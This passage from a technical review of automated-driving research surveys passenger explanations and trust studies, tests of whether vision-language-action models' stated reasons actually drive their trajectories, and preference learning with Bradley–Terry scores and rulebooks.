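The effects would probably differ in size in a commercial service, because two thirds of the study's explanations were wrong and repeating each scene made the wording stand out. People who trusted automated vehicles more at the start gave higher ratings throughout. The study had no version without an explanation, so it didn't test whether a correct explanation is better than none, or whether an occasional error is worse than giving no explanations. Kaufman and colleagues nonetheless suggest that developers should perhaps leave explanations out unless they are confident in their accuracy.

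### Telling people what the system can't do

A passenger can also learn about a car's limits before the ride. Such information raised trust in a 56-person simulator study by Khastgir and colleagues, in which participants sat on the passenger side with an emergency stop button. Of the two automated systems, the weaker could handle one of five planned hazards and the stronger could handle four. Participants earned points for staying in automated mode and for stopping the car when it needed help. They lost points for unnecessary stops and a great many for a crash, which also ended the ride. Eight people dropped out because of simulator sickness or technical problems.

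After participants took a first ride without information, a researcher read them a script about the system's limits and the reasons for them. The script explained, for example, that a cheap camera has trouble in fog, rain or bright sun, so that participants could anticipate other situations with poor visibility.

| | Weak system, before | Weak system, after | Strong system, before | Strong system, after |
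|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system (out of 100) | 32.4 | 65.4 | 54.2 | 70.5 |
| Crashes per person | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Unnecessary stops per person | 0.47 | 2.67 | 2.41 | 1.67 |

With the weak system, people said they trusted the car twice as much on the second ride as on the first, yet they stopped it unnecessarily more than five times as often. The increase in unnecessary stops may partly come from the rules of the experiment, because a crash cut the ride short. All 21 people in this group crashed on the first ride, which left less time for such stops. On the second ride, 13 of them avoided a crash, so their higher trust could reflect a better outcome as well as better information.

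The ride with information also always came second, so people had already met some of the hazards. A comparison group of 15 took two rides without information, and their trust did not rise significantly. But they switched between the weak and the strong system, so they did not practise with one system as the others had. With the strong system, which only 12 people used, crashes and unnecessary stops did not change significantly.

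Participants also rated their ability to work with the system by allowing for its limits, but that rating did not rise significantly (p = 0.065). Most crashes happened because people pressed the button too late, and some complained that the car gave no warnings. A passenger who knows that a camera works poorly in fog still can't tell whether it has missed the traffic light ahead.

Information during the ride could fill that gap. Ma and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Beller and colleagues in which a symbol with an uncertain expression appeared when the automation's confidence was low. Drivers who saw the symbol responded faster and more safely to critical failures and trusted the system more than drivers who didn't. A passenger with no controls can't respond in the same way, so information about the system's limits is mainly useful to her before the ride, when she can still decide not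 to go.

### Better understanding or a better rating

Higher trust doesn't show that a passenger understands the car better. Omeiza and colleagues did not include a ride without explanations, partly because earlier research had found that even placebo explanations, which contain no useful information, have positive effects. An explanation such as "Waiting because the car has to wait" might therefore raise a trust rating without helping the passenger predict when the car will move off.

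Many experiments can't distinguish these effects. Ma and colleagues checked beforehand that people could match the symbols to their meanings, but recorded only attitudes in the experiment itself. In Schneider and colleagues' 36-person shuttle study, passengers with the driving-data display found the shuttle easier to use, enjoyed the ride more and felt more in control than those without it. The two groups' ratings of trust, perceived safety and transparency did not differ significantly. Schneider and colleagues conclude that the display improved understanding of the shuttle's actions, but transparency, probably their closest measure of understanding, showed no significant improvement.

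*What Did My Car Say?* surveyed participants directly about their understanding, but only as a matter of opinion. After the videos, they agreed less that they understood why automated vehicles make their decisions. Their general trust in such vehicles had not changed significantly, so felt understanding can evidently change without a matching change in trust.

The studies by Koo and colleagues and by Khastgir and colleagues recorded both trust and what people did, and in each the two measures diverged. Koo's drivers trusted the car most when it gave only the reasons for its actions, but drove most safely when it also described the actions. After learning the weak system's limits, Khastgir's participants crashed it less often but stopped it needlessly more often. A developer who chose explanations by trust ratings alone would miss these differences in behavior.

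Researchers could test the understanding of passengers who don't drive by pausing the ride and asking them what the car will do next, or whether it has detected the cyclist ahead. Some scenes should end with the car making a mistake. If an explanation improves understanding, passengers should answer more accurately and trust the car less when it is about to make a mistake.

The test should also include passengers who aren't watching the road. The viewers in Kaufman and colleagues' study could see that the "cyclist" was a pedestrian, but the paper cites research by Cabitza and colleagues in which non-experts tended to miss errors in explanations and believe the system. A wrong explanation may likewise reassure a passenger who is looking at her phone as much as a correct one would.

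## How explanations are produced, and whether they match the policy

An explanation can describe the scene accurately but be wrong about why the policy acted. Suppose a car stops at a zebra crossing with a pedestrian on it, and the display reads "Stopping for a pedestrian." The message is plausible because the passenger can see the pedestrian, but it is faithful only if the pedestrian caused the policy to stop. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) imagine a policy that has learned to stop at crossings, even empty ones, but does not stop for a pedestrian who crosses elsewhere.

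| Scene | Policy that stops for pedestrians | Policy that stops for crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian on a crossing | Stops | Stops |
| Empty crossing | Drives on | Stops |
| Pedestrian crossing elsewhere | Stops | Drives on |

When a pedestrian is on the crossing, a car with either policy stops, and the message seems right in both cases. Only changing the scene would show which policy the car has. People who explain driving from what they see don't change the scene, and much of the software that explains driving was trained on their explanations.

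### Learning from people's reasons

*Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) introduced an early dataset, BDD-X. Online workers were asked to watch dashcam videos as though they were driving instructors. They entered what the driver did in one box and why in another. The dataset covers 77 hours of driving in 6,984 videos, with more than 26,000 explained actions.

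Kim and colleagues then trained a controller to predict the human drivers' acceleration and changes of course. It produces an attention map, which gives some parts of the image more weight than others. A second network takes the video and the controller's output and generates a sentence about what the car is doing and why. The researchers built three versions of this second network. One used the controller's attention map directly. Another had its own map but was penalized in training when that map differed from the controller's. The last had its own map and no penalty, so it could base its explanation on parts of the image that the controller had ignored.

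Human judges rated explanations for 250 video segments and accepted 66.0% of those from the version with the penalty, 64.0% from the unconstrained version and 62.4% from the version that shared the controller's map. The unconstrained version ranked between the two constrained ones, and only nine explanations separated first from last, so the ratings are almost no help in telling which explanations depended on what the controller had used. Automatic scores favoured the two constrained versions more clearly, but those scores measure similarity to the onlookers' sentences. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a controller can give weight to image regions that have no effect on its output.

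An onlooker can only infer why a human driver braked, and the controller has only learned to brake at similar moments, so the onlooker's reason may not be the controller's. *NARRATE* (Yousefi Zadeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) avoided the first problem by asking the drivers themselves. The researchers recorded 35 experienced drivers, five of them licensed instructors, on a 14.5 km route in Brisbane. The drivers explained their actions aloud as they drove or when a researcher asked just afterwards. If talking was unsafe or an answer was too brief, they explained the event after the drive while watching a 15-second replay. The researchers then asked what they had done and why, what they had noticed, and what could have happened otherwise.

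The dataset contains 2,050 events, and 333 of them have explanations from both during and after the drive. Explanations given in the car had a median length of 13 words, compared with 19 for those given afterwards. The later explanations more often used words that reconstruct the scene, so some of the extra detail may come from the replay rather than the driver's memory of making the decision.

Annotators marked whether each explanation mentioned something the driver had noticed, what it meant for the driving, and what might happen next. They marked about 70% of explanations as mentioning what might happen next, but this figure depends heavily on the annotator. On a shared sample of 303 events, one annotator marked 13% of explanations this way, while the other two marked 60% and 72%.

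Yousefi Zadeh and colleagues also trained small language models to write the drivers' explanations from labels for the action and its context, plus the car's speed and acceleration. The best model scored 0.036 on BLEU-4, a measure of shared wording on which an identical text scores 1. The score is low partly because drivers can explain the same action in many valid ways, and BLEU-4 penalizes differences in wording. Even a perfect score would show only that the model could reproduce what drivers say, so a car could give an experienced driver's reason for braking when its policy made it brake for another reason.

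More detailed annotation has the same limit. For *CASCADE* (Schmalfuss, Paschalidou and colleagues, 2026), experts spent between half an hour and two hours on each 20-second clip, linking actions to their causes. If a car stops because a van ahead has stopped at a stop sign, the annotation links the car's stop to the van's, and the van's stop to the sign. The dataset has 2,066 clips and about 3,700 causal links, and software can check a model's stated causes against them one by one. A match shows that the model gave the cause experts saw in the recorded drive, but that may not be why the model chose its own trajectory.

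### Causes from a planner

Some planners predict what other road users will do, score several possible manoeuvres and choose the one with the best score. An engineer can find out what caused such a planner's decision by changing the scene and running the planner again. Balint Gyevnar and colleagues have developed causal explanations of this kind for automated driving by simulating how a scene could have unfolded differently.

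A car waits behind a parked van while two cars approach. If the engineer removes the van, the car drives on in its lane, so the van is one cause of the wait. If she removes only one of the oncoming cars, the car still waits for the other. It overtakes when both are gone. Removing one oncoming car at a time would therefore suggest that neither mattered, so the engineer has to try combinations, and each road user she adds doubles their number.

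The explanation is faithful to the planner, so if the planner has misjudged the scene, the explanation includes the mistake. The method is harder to apply to an end-to-end policy, which may have no list of road users to delete from.

A separate language model can easily supply an explanation for a learned policy, but with less assurance that the explanation is right. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (Braoui, Bouali and Farhi, 2026) simulates a car whose policy receives only eight numbers, including the passenger's command, the gap to the vehicle ahead, the colour of the next traffic light and the distance to a pedestrian on a crossing. When the car's action conflicts with the passenger's request, for example to drive faster, GPT-4.1-mini writes a justification, but it plays no part in choosing the action.

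The training method shows how an explanation could differ from what made the policy brake. Early versions of the policy stopped too soon or drove through crossings, so Braoui and colleagues placed a virtual vehicle at the stop line whenever the light turned yellow or red or the software detected a pedestrian. The policy could then treat every stop as following another vehicle. It may therefore brake because the gap ahead is closing, while the passenger reads about a pedestrian. The pedestrian is still an indirect cause here, because detecting one is what places the virtual vehicle. The policy has only eight inputs, so a researcher could check directly by changing the pedestrian's distance, keeping the other seven inputs fixed, and seeing whether the car still brakes.

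### Critical states

Huang and colleagues proposed showing people the situations in which a policy considers its choice of action most important. They define these critical states from action values. The value *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total future reward that the policy expects if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and then acts as well as it can. A state is critical when the best action is much better than an action chosen at random:

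max<sub>*a*</sub> *Q*(*s*, *a*) − average<sub>*a*</sub> *Q*(*s*, *a*) > *t*

where *t* is a threshold that the researcher sets. With a pedestrian on the crossing, keeping speed might have a value of −90, gentle braking −30 and hard braking 0. The average is −40, so the gap is 40. On an empty road the same actions might have values of 10, 9 and 5, with an average of 8 and a gap of 2. With a threshold of 10, only the crossing is critical.

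To test the idea, the researchers trained two policies to steer past slower cars on a simulated motorway, one for 10,000 iterations and the other for 3,000. Their crash rates were similar, at one per 700 and one per 640 time steps respectively. This was partly because the cars could not brake and some crashes were unavoidable. But the less-trained policy failed in a few simple situations that the other handled.

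Sixty people recruited online saw both policies. One group saw ten critical states for each, another saw a minute of driving, and the last saw randomly chosen states. Everyone then rated how much they trusted each policy and how likely they would be to take control in a series of traffic situations. People who had seen critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the less-trained policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). The other two groups did not distinguish significantly between the policies. People who had seen critical states also trusted the better policy more, but the difference was not significant, so the trust rating was less sensitive than the question about taking control.

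The evidence comes from one pair of policies, and nobody had to take control of a moving car. People who are shown critical states also have to notice which important situations are missing. In a related experiment with the video game Pong, seeing a policy that overlooked an important situation did not significantly lower people's trust in it. Still, the method draws on values the policy learned, so it could expose the policy that stops for crossings. A passenger who saw an empty crossing among the critical states would have reason to doubt that the car stops because of pedestrians.

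### Text that comes before the trajectory

Vision-language-action models combine a language model with a driving policy. They take in camera images, write a description or a reason, and then produce a trajectory. In Nvidia's Alpamayo models, the text is a single sentence, such as "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side." Because the text comes before the trajectory, a passenger could easily take it for the reason behind the action.

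According to Schmalfuss and colleagues, GPT-5 produced most of the reasoning labels for Alpamayo-R1, and people labelled a subset of about 10%. Alpamayo-R1 therefore learned its reasoning largely from another model's account of recorded drives.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) checked how often the text and the planned path agreed on direction in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They took scenes in which the car would move left or right according to the text, and recorded the side on which the planned path ended.

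| Model and dataset | Scenes with a stated direction | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 202 | 93% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 74 | 89% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 121 | 49% |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 155 | 46% |

For the Alpamayo models, the stated direction predicted which side the path ended on no better than chance. The test may underrate them, because a car that nudges right around a truck can be back in the middle of its lane by the end of the path, or to the left if the road bends left. But the median end positions of Alpamayo 1.5's "left" and "right" paths were only 0.01 metres apart, so the text was at best a poor guide to where the car would go.

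Agreement on speed also varied. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran three models in the CARLA driving simulator and checked whether each model's text and action agreed on speeding up, slowing down or keeping speed. They resolved ambiguous wording in the models' favor. For ORION, text and action agreed in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the scene and the distance. Agreement fell to 40% for Alpamayo-R1 close to crossing pedestrians and to 13% for Alpamayo 1.5 on the approach to a stopped car. The main reason was that the cars had already slowed to a crawl while the text still called for slowing down. CARLA's images were also unlike the real ones Nvidia had used to train the Alpamayo models.

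ORION's text agreed best with its actions but was the least reliable about the scene. In 60% to 72% of cases in the pedestrian scenes, it mentioned things that were not there, compared with 3% to 21% for the Alpamayo models. Its answers contradicted each other in 14% of a sample that the researchers checked by hand.

### Changing the reason to test it

A vehicle's explanation and its action can agree because both are based on the same image. Testing whether the explanation affects the action requires replacing the explanation and keeping everything else the same. Nguyen and colleagues did this on an empty simulated road with a green light.

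The researchers first removed Alpamayo 1.5's own text and reinserted it. The planned path did not change, so the editing procedure had no effect of its own. They then substituted text about a pedestrian, but kept the images of an empty road and the same random numbers that the model uses to generate a path. The planned distance over the next two seconds fell by an average of 0.35 metres. Text about a car had a similar effect, and text calling for acceleration lengthened the path. The changes followed the meaning of the words, so the text was one of the causes of the action.

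| Model | Text put in place of its own | Average change in planned distance |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5, after 2 s | Its own text again | 0.00 m |
| | Pedestrian ahead | −0.35 m |
| | Car ahead | −0.39 m |
| | Accelerate | +0.08 m |
| ORION, after 3 s | Text from a moment when it braked | −0.44 m |
| | The same words, shuffled | −0.43 m |
| | "depicts", repeated | −0.85 m |

ORION failed the test even though its text agreed well with its actions. Changing the text changed its path, but nonsense text had as much effect as meaningful text, and an instruction to accelerate made it brake. A researcher who tried only the first ORION text in the table would have wrongly concluded that the model's stated reasons governed its driving.

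The false text had a real but small effect on Alpamayo 1.5 at any one moment. A shortfall of 0.35 metres after two seconds corresponds to extra braking of about 0.17 m/s², roughly an eighth of the braking in the gentlest stop in the earlier crossing example. The effect built up when the researchers repeated the text throughout a drive, and after 5.9 seconds the car with the pedestrian text was 14.9 metres behind where it would otherwise have been. Nguyen and colleagues regard these effect sizes as upper limits, because a model may depend more on the text when the images are unfamiliar.

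Manalu and colleagues tested four models, mostly on real images. To account for a model reacting to any new wording, they subtracted how far the path moved when they paraphrased the text from how far it moved when they deleted the text or changed its meaning. On one dataset, deleting AutoVLA's text moved its path 0.45 metres more than a paraphrase did, but substituting a decision from another scene moved it only 0.01 metres more. AutoVLA's path seems to depend on the presence of some text but only slightly on its meaning.

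Alpamayo 1.5 again responded to the meaning of its text. When the researchers rewrote the decision in that text, the path moved by an extra 0.64 metres on average, about a fifth of the change from blanking the cameras. Manalu and colleagues call this weak coupling, but blanking the cameras is an extreme comparison. A car that correctly switched from nudging right to nudging left might need to move its path by only a metre or so. Their measure also records only how far the path moved, not whether it moved as the new text required.

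Both studies found that Alpamayo 1.5 responds to meaning more consistently than Alpamayo-R1 does. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the newer model's extra training, which was meant to make its text and actions agree. But they also report that it has a stronger underlying model and more training data, so we can't tell from this comparison which change caused the difference.

Researchers can also test an explanation by removing its stated cause from the image. Manalu and colleagues edited real camera images to remove the object a model had named, such as a stopped truck, along with its shadow and reflections. The models then wrote new text that no longer mentioned the object, but their paths did not always change to match. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5's text changed from nudging right to nudging left while its path stayed nearly the same. The researchers don't report how often this happened.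 Editing the image shows whether the text responds to the scene, but testing whether the action depends on the text requires changing the text alone.

### How much the text should steer

A faithful explanation can make a car more dangerous if the text is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues put obstacles in Alpamayo 1.5's simulated path and repeatedly inserted text saying that the road was clear. The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three of four. With its own text, it had stopped every time. Even with the inserted text, it stopped for a car blocking the lane. A model whose driving did not depend on its text would have been safer in these trials, but the text would not have explained its driving.

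Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, looked for a setting between these extremes. Alpamayo 1.5 starts each trajectory from random noise and refines it in several steps. At every step, Seo and Joa calculated the next change twice, once with the text and once without it, and combined the results:

change = change without text + *w* × (change with text − change without text)

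A weight *w* of 0 removes the text's influence, 1 leaves it unchanged, and 2 doubles it. To learn when to use each weight, the researchers tried every available weight at a step, completed the trajectory each time, and compared it with the recorded drive. They then trained small networks to predict the best weight in new scenes.

In 358 simulated scenes, removing the text brought Alpamayo's plans 3.3% closer to the recorded drives than following it in full. Giving the text a constant weight of 0.5 brought them 10.3% closer, and the learned weights brought them 16.5% closer. But when the car drove through 300 other scenes, it avoided leaving the road or causing a collision in 243 scenes without the text, 252 with the original model and 262 with the learned weights. Each version drove each scene once, so a difference of ten scenes is modest evidence that one version drives better.

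These results measure whether the text helps the car drive, and a reason can help without accurately explaining the action. Reducing the weight also makes the text less useful as an explanation. At a weight of 0.2, a passenger would read the same confidently worded sentence as at 1, although it had far less influence on the path. A designer using this method would need to withhold the sentence when the weight is low, or find another explanation.

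## Learning a score for manoeuvres from people's choices

Developers have to turn people's judgements into numbers before they can use them to change how a car drives. They can ask people to choose between two trajectories through the same scene, then fit a score that predicts the choices. Differences in how people use a rating scale don't matter with this method.

### The Bradley–Terry model

*The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) collected such choices for the self-driving company Motional. One pair of videos showed a simulated car coming too close to other vehicles, on its right in one video and on its left in the other. Eleven of 14 people chose the video in which the car had more room on its left.

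The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, treats each trajectory as having a score *s*. The probability that a person chooses trajectory A over trajectory B depends only on the gap between their scores:

*P*(A over B) = exp(*s*<sub>A</sub>) ÷ (exp(*s*<sub>A</sub>) + exp(*s*<sub>B</sub>)) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a wider gap between them moves it closer to 0% or 100%. Rearranged, the formula gives the gap as the natural logarithm of the odds. For the 11-to-3 vote, the gap is ln(11/3), or about 1.3.

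The model can also predict comparisons that nobody has made. If A scores 1.3 more than B, and B scores 0.7 more than C, then A scores 2.0 more than C, and the model predicts that 88% of people would choose A over C. If people do compare A with C and the vote comes out differently, fitting the model finds the scores that make all the votes together most probable. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predictions, so a score of 2 means nothing by itself. Scores from different scenes can't be compared either, because people only choose between drives through the same scene.

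### A score from driving features

A planner needs scores for trajectories that nobody has voted on. The usual solution is to describe each trajectory by a few measured features, such as its speed or its distance from other vehicles, and to make the score a weighted sum of them:

*s*(trajectory) = *w*<sub>1</sub>φ<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>φ<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>φ<sub>n</sub>

The features φ come from the trajectory, and the weights *w* come from people's choices. To find the weights, a developer maximises the total log-probability of the choices people made, usually minus a penalty on large weights:

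Σ ln *P*(chosen over rejected) − ½λ(*w*<sub>1</sub>² + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>²)

This is logistic regression on the differences between the two trajectories' features. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a car can pass a parked van closely, which breaks a clearance rule by 0.6 units, or cross the centre line, which breaks a lane rule by 0.4 units. If the score drops by 2 points for each unit of lost clearance and 1 point for each unit of lane crossing, passing closely scores −1.2 and crossing the line scores −0.4. Crossing the line scores 0.8 higher, so the model predicts that 69% of people would choose it. Doubling both weights leaves the ranking the same but raises the prediction to 83%, because larger weights imply more consistent choices.

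If 11 of 14 people chose to cross the line, the gap should be 1.3. Weights of 2.8 for clearance and 1 for the lane would fit this vote, but so would 4.8 and 4. The developer can't tell which weights are right from one vote, however large. They need votes on other pairs of manoeuvres, in which the trade-off between clearance and lane position is different.

The developer also has to choose the right features. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, warn that a hand-written list can leave out something people care about. They used a neural network to learn an extra feature from people's choices, which improved predictions in a driving task. However, the extra feature has no name, and the researchers had to analyse it further to interpret it.

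### Choosing the next pair

People tire of answering questions, and each answer carries little information. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, therefore let an algorithm choose which pair to show next. The algorithm keeps a probability distribution over all the weights a person might have. After each answer, it lowers the probability of weights that made that answer unlikely. It then looks for the pair that will remove the most probability whichever way the person answers:

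maximise, over pairs, the smaller of E[1 − *P*(A over B)] and E[1 − *P*(B over A)]

E is the average over the weights that are still possible. The smaller value is large only when the algorithm can't predict the answer.

Suppose a developer wants to know how many seconds of delay a passenger would accept to give a cyclist half a metre more room, and that 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds seem equally likely. The score gap is the acceptable delay minus the actual delay, in seconds.

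| Pair shown | Value the algorithm maximises | Expected information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra room costs 3 seconds | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Extra room costs half a second | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Two identical drives | 0.50 | 0 |

Asking the passenger about a 3-second delay is much more informative than asking about a half-second one, because nearly everyone would accept half a second. If she accepts 3 seconds, the probability that her limit is 4 or 8 seconds rises from 50% to 82%.

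The last row shows a flaw in the method. Two identical drives get the highest possible value because the person is equally likely to choose either, but the developer learns nothing from the choice. *APReL* (2021), which describes a software library for this kind of learning, reports that later researchers found the optimisation ill-posed and identified cases where it fails. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) proposes choosing pairs by expected information instead, which favours questions whose answers the algorithm can't predict but the person can give easily.

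Sadigh and colleagues' algorithm constructs both trajectories from scratch, along with the movements of the other car. In simulated driving, it found the right weights faster than methods that chose pairs at random or from a fixed set. But constructing pairs is slow. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) report that each driving question took 79 seconds to generate on average. Generating ten at a time from a prepared set cut this to about 5 seconds per question. However, later questions in a batch can't be based on the answers to earlier ones, so people may have to answer more questions.

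Bıyık and Sadigh also had ten people answer 150 questions about driving. About 70 answers were enough to produce sensible steering at a fixed speed, and most people's weights were similar. But one person preferred colliding to leaving the road, and another saw some collisions as near-misses that were acceptable for keeping up speed. The algorithm fits weights to answers like these in the same way as to any others.

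### The Reasonable Crowd

Motional's dataset is much larger, and its researchers chose the pairs themselves. They created 576 drives through 92 simulated traffic scenarios, many of which forced a trade-off between driving rules. Sixty-five people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, watched pairs of videos and picked the one in each pair that showed "more reasonable driving behavior". All of them had passed a test of easy comparisons and reported driving more than 20,000 miles in North America. They gave 40,560 answers on 1,682 pairs, an average of 24 per pair.

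Helou and colleagues described each drive by how far it broke 14 rules. The rules covered collisions, staying on the road, keeping clear of pedestrians and vehicles, slowing for people in the car's path, yielding, driving on the correct side, the speed limit and staying in lane. Drives broke four rules on average, and about 4% broke none.

The votes were often lopsided. In 763 pairs, more than 90% of people chose the same drive, but in 180 pairs the split was no wider than 60 to 40. Helou and colleagues fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the votes and labelled the drive with the higher score in each pair as the more reasonable one. They then tested how well various models reproduced these labels from the rule violations.

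### How a rulebook ranks two trajectories

One of the models was a rulebook. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues had developed this format at the self-driving company nuTonomy and described it in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule in a rulebook is a function that measures how badly a trajectory violates it, with zero for full compliance. A speed-limit rule, for instance, might count the seconds spent above the limit. The rulebook ranks the rules by priority but can leave some of them unordered. Censi and colleagues would ideally have national regulations set the priorities.

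Trajectory *x* is at least as good as trajectory *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more, there is a higher-priority rule that *y* violates more. Censi and colleagues illustrate this with a car that meets an obstacle in its lane:

| Trajectory | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane line | Too close to the obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| *b* | No | No | Yes | Second shortest |
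| *c* | No | Yes | No | Second longest |
| *d* | No | Yes | No | Longest |

In Censi and colleagues' rulebook, getting past the obstacle has the highest priority and a short path the lowest. Lane keeping and clearance come in between, and neither has priority over the other. Trajectory *a* ranks last because it breaks the top rule. Trajectory *c* beats *d* because it is shorter and otherwise equal. The rulebook can't rank *b* against *c*, because *b* violates clearance and *c* violates lane keeping. Trajectory *b* would be the best if lane keeping ranked above clearance, and *c* would be the best if clearance ranked above lane keeping. Censi and colleagues consider such gaps useful because engineers can then decide details that the rule-writers don't care about.

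Experts wrote Motional's rulebook without seeing the crowd's choices. Collisions with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users have the highest priority, followed by collisions with vehicles and leaving the road. Side clearance comes further down, and the lowest rules include the speed limit and staying in lane. To rank two drives, Helou and colleagues find the highest-priority rule that each one breaks. They rank the drive whose broken rule has lower priority as better. If that rule is the same for both, the drive with the smaller violation ranks higher.

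The rulebook did not rank the two drives in 118 pairs, or 7%. In some of these, neither drive broke a rule. In most, the choice was between room on the left and room on the right, which the experts had not ranked. The 11-to-3 vote was on one of these pairs, so the crowd had a fairly clear preference between drives that the rulebook did not rank.

### The rulebook and the learned models

The rulebook's ranking matched the crowd's label on 78.9% of the pairs it could rank. The median annotator agreed with the label on 84.1% of the pairs they judged. The comparison slightly favours the annotators, because their own votes helped determine the labels.

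For the 118 remaining pairs, Helou and colleagues added a small decision tree, which classifies a pair through a short series of questions about rule violations. They compared this combination with models trained only on the crowd's labels, including a random forest, which takes a majority vote among many decision trees and is therefore harder to interpret than a single tree. They tested every trained model on scenarios left out of its training data.

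| Model | All pairs | Split of 60–40 or closer | More than 90% agreed | Share of annotators who beat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 82.3% | 60.9% | 93.3% | 61% |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% | 54.3% | 90.4% | 71% |
| Rulebook with decision tree | 78.4% | 57.4% | 86.8% | 76% |
| Decision tree alone | 76.4% | 56.5% | 86.4% | 77% |

The overall differences are small given that each figure varied by two to four points between repeated tests. None of the models did much better than chance when the crowd was nearly evenly divided, and the labels in those cases might well have changed with a different crowd. Impressively, experts who had never seen the data did about as well as a logistic regression trained on it.

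The models made different kinds of mistakes. In one pair of drives, the car hit a vehicle in one and a vulnerable road user in the other, and 29 of 34 people chose the collision with the vehicle. The rulebook ranked the drives the same way, because hitting a person breaks its top rule. The logistic regression and the random forest both ranked hitting the person as more reasonable. About 14% of all pairs included a collision, and the training gave these pairs no extra weight. In a weighted sum, enough small violations can also outweigh a serious one.

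A rulebook fails in the opposite way, because it can't make such trade-offs. In another pair, the car either passed far too close to a vehicle on its right or strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. All 14 people chose the straying, but the rulebook ranked it lower because driving on the correct side has a higher priority than side clearance. Suppose the violations measured 0.8 for clearance and 0.05 for straying. A weighted sum would match people's choice unless its weight for straying was more than 16 times its weight for clearance. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring violations of a higher-priority rule when they fall below a threshold learned from data.

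Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, tested a newer rulebook on the same choices. It sorts 19 rules into groups, such as safety-critical rules and rules that make the car predictable to others, and gives each group a priority. They left out the progress and comfort rules because of dataset limitations. The new rulebook matched 80.9% of the labels, and 81.8% after they tuned its thresholds. Choosing separate priorities for each scenario raised the figure to about 86%, but they appear to have chosen those priorities using the same votes they scored them on, so this figure doesn't show how well the method would do in a new scenario.

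The wording of a rule also matters. When Chang and colleagues checked whether only the centre of the car, instead of its whole body, was on the correct side of the road, the rulebook's choice changed in 69 pairs. In one scenario, pedestrians walked up close to the car. The default rulebook favoured changing lane to give them room, but most people wanted the car to hold its course. Chang and colleagues think this was because the pedestrians had caused the violation, which a rule that measures only distance doesn't account for.

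They attribute much of the remaining disagreement to differences between people. That can't explain all of it, at least for the older rulebook, which with its decision tree was wrong on 13% (about 100) of the pairs on which more than nine in ten people agreed.

Developers can also combine the two approaches. Censi and colleagues suggest learning less important details from data, such as how much room to leave an obstacle, while keeping fixed safety rules at the top of the hierarchy. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that a rule can represent comfort or user preferences as well as law. A score learned from a crowd could therefore be one of the lower rules. It would decide between equally safe trajectories, but it could never justify a collision.

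### Agreement and severity

The 29-to-5 vote against hitting a vulnerable road user gives a gap of ln(29/5), or about 1.8, and the 11-to-3 vote about side clearance gives 1.3. These gaps don't measure how much worse one outcome is than the other. If they did, the choice between hitting a person and hitting a vehicle would matter only slightly more than the choice of which side to leave too little room on. The difference between the gaps is about 0.5 with a standard error of 0.8, so we can't tell from these votes which gap is larger.

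A vote measures how many people agree, and people can agree unanimously about something trivial. In another of Motional's pairs, the car either stayed in its lane or changed lane to keep further from a pedestrian who was off the road. All 14 people chose staying in lane. They apparently thought the lane change was overcautious, which is a much smaller fault than hitting someone.

People can also disagree for reasons unrelated to the size of the difference. Helou and colleagues acknowledge that their videos didn't always show clearly whether a collision had happened. We would expect the 29-to-5 vote if ten people couldn't tell and guessed, while the other 24 all thought that hitting a person was far worse. An 11-to-3 vote could come from 14 people who each leaned slightly the same way, or from 11 with a strong preference and 3 with the opposite one. The Bradley–Terry model gives the same gap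 in either case.

Votes carry some information about how different two drives are. The random forest's confidence correlated with agreement among annotators (0.73), although its training labels didn't include the size of the majority. So people tended to agree more on pairs that differed clearly in their rule violations. But a large difference in measured violations isn't necessarily a large difference in harm.

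A unanimous vote is also a problem for the fit, because the odds are 14 to 0 and their logarithm is infinite. Under the model, the chance that all 14 people agree is 51% with a gap of 3, 91% with a gap of 5 and 99.9% with a gap of 10. A larger gap always fits better, so the scores grow without limit. The penalty on large values stops this, but the size of the gap then depends largely on the penalty. The table shows the gap for each vote when the developer fits that vote alone, with a penalty of ½λ times the gap squared.

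| Vote | No penalty | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 to 3 (side clearance) | 1.30 | 1.29 | 1.25 | 0.94 |
| 29 to 5 (person or vehicle) | 1.76 | 1.75 | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 14 to 0 (staying in lane) | Infinite | 5.53 | 3.63 | 1.87 |

The divided votes barely change until the penalty is strong. The gap for the unanimous vote falls by two thirds, only because of a setting the developer chose. Staying in lane has a larger gap than avoiding the person at every setting.

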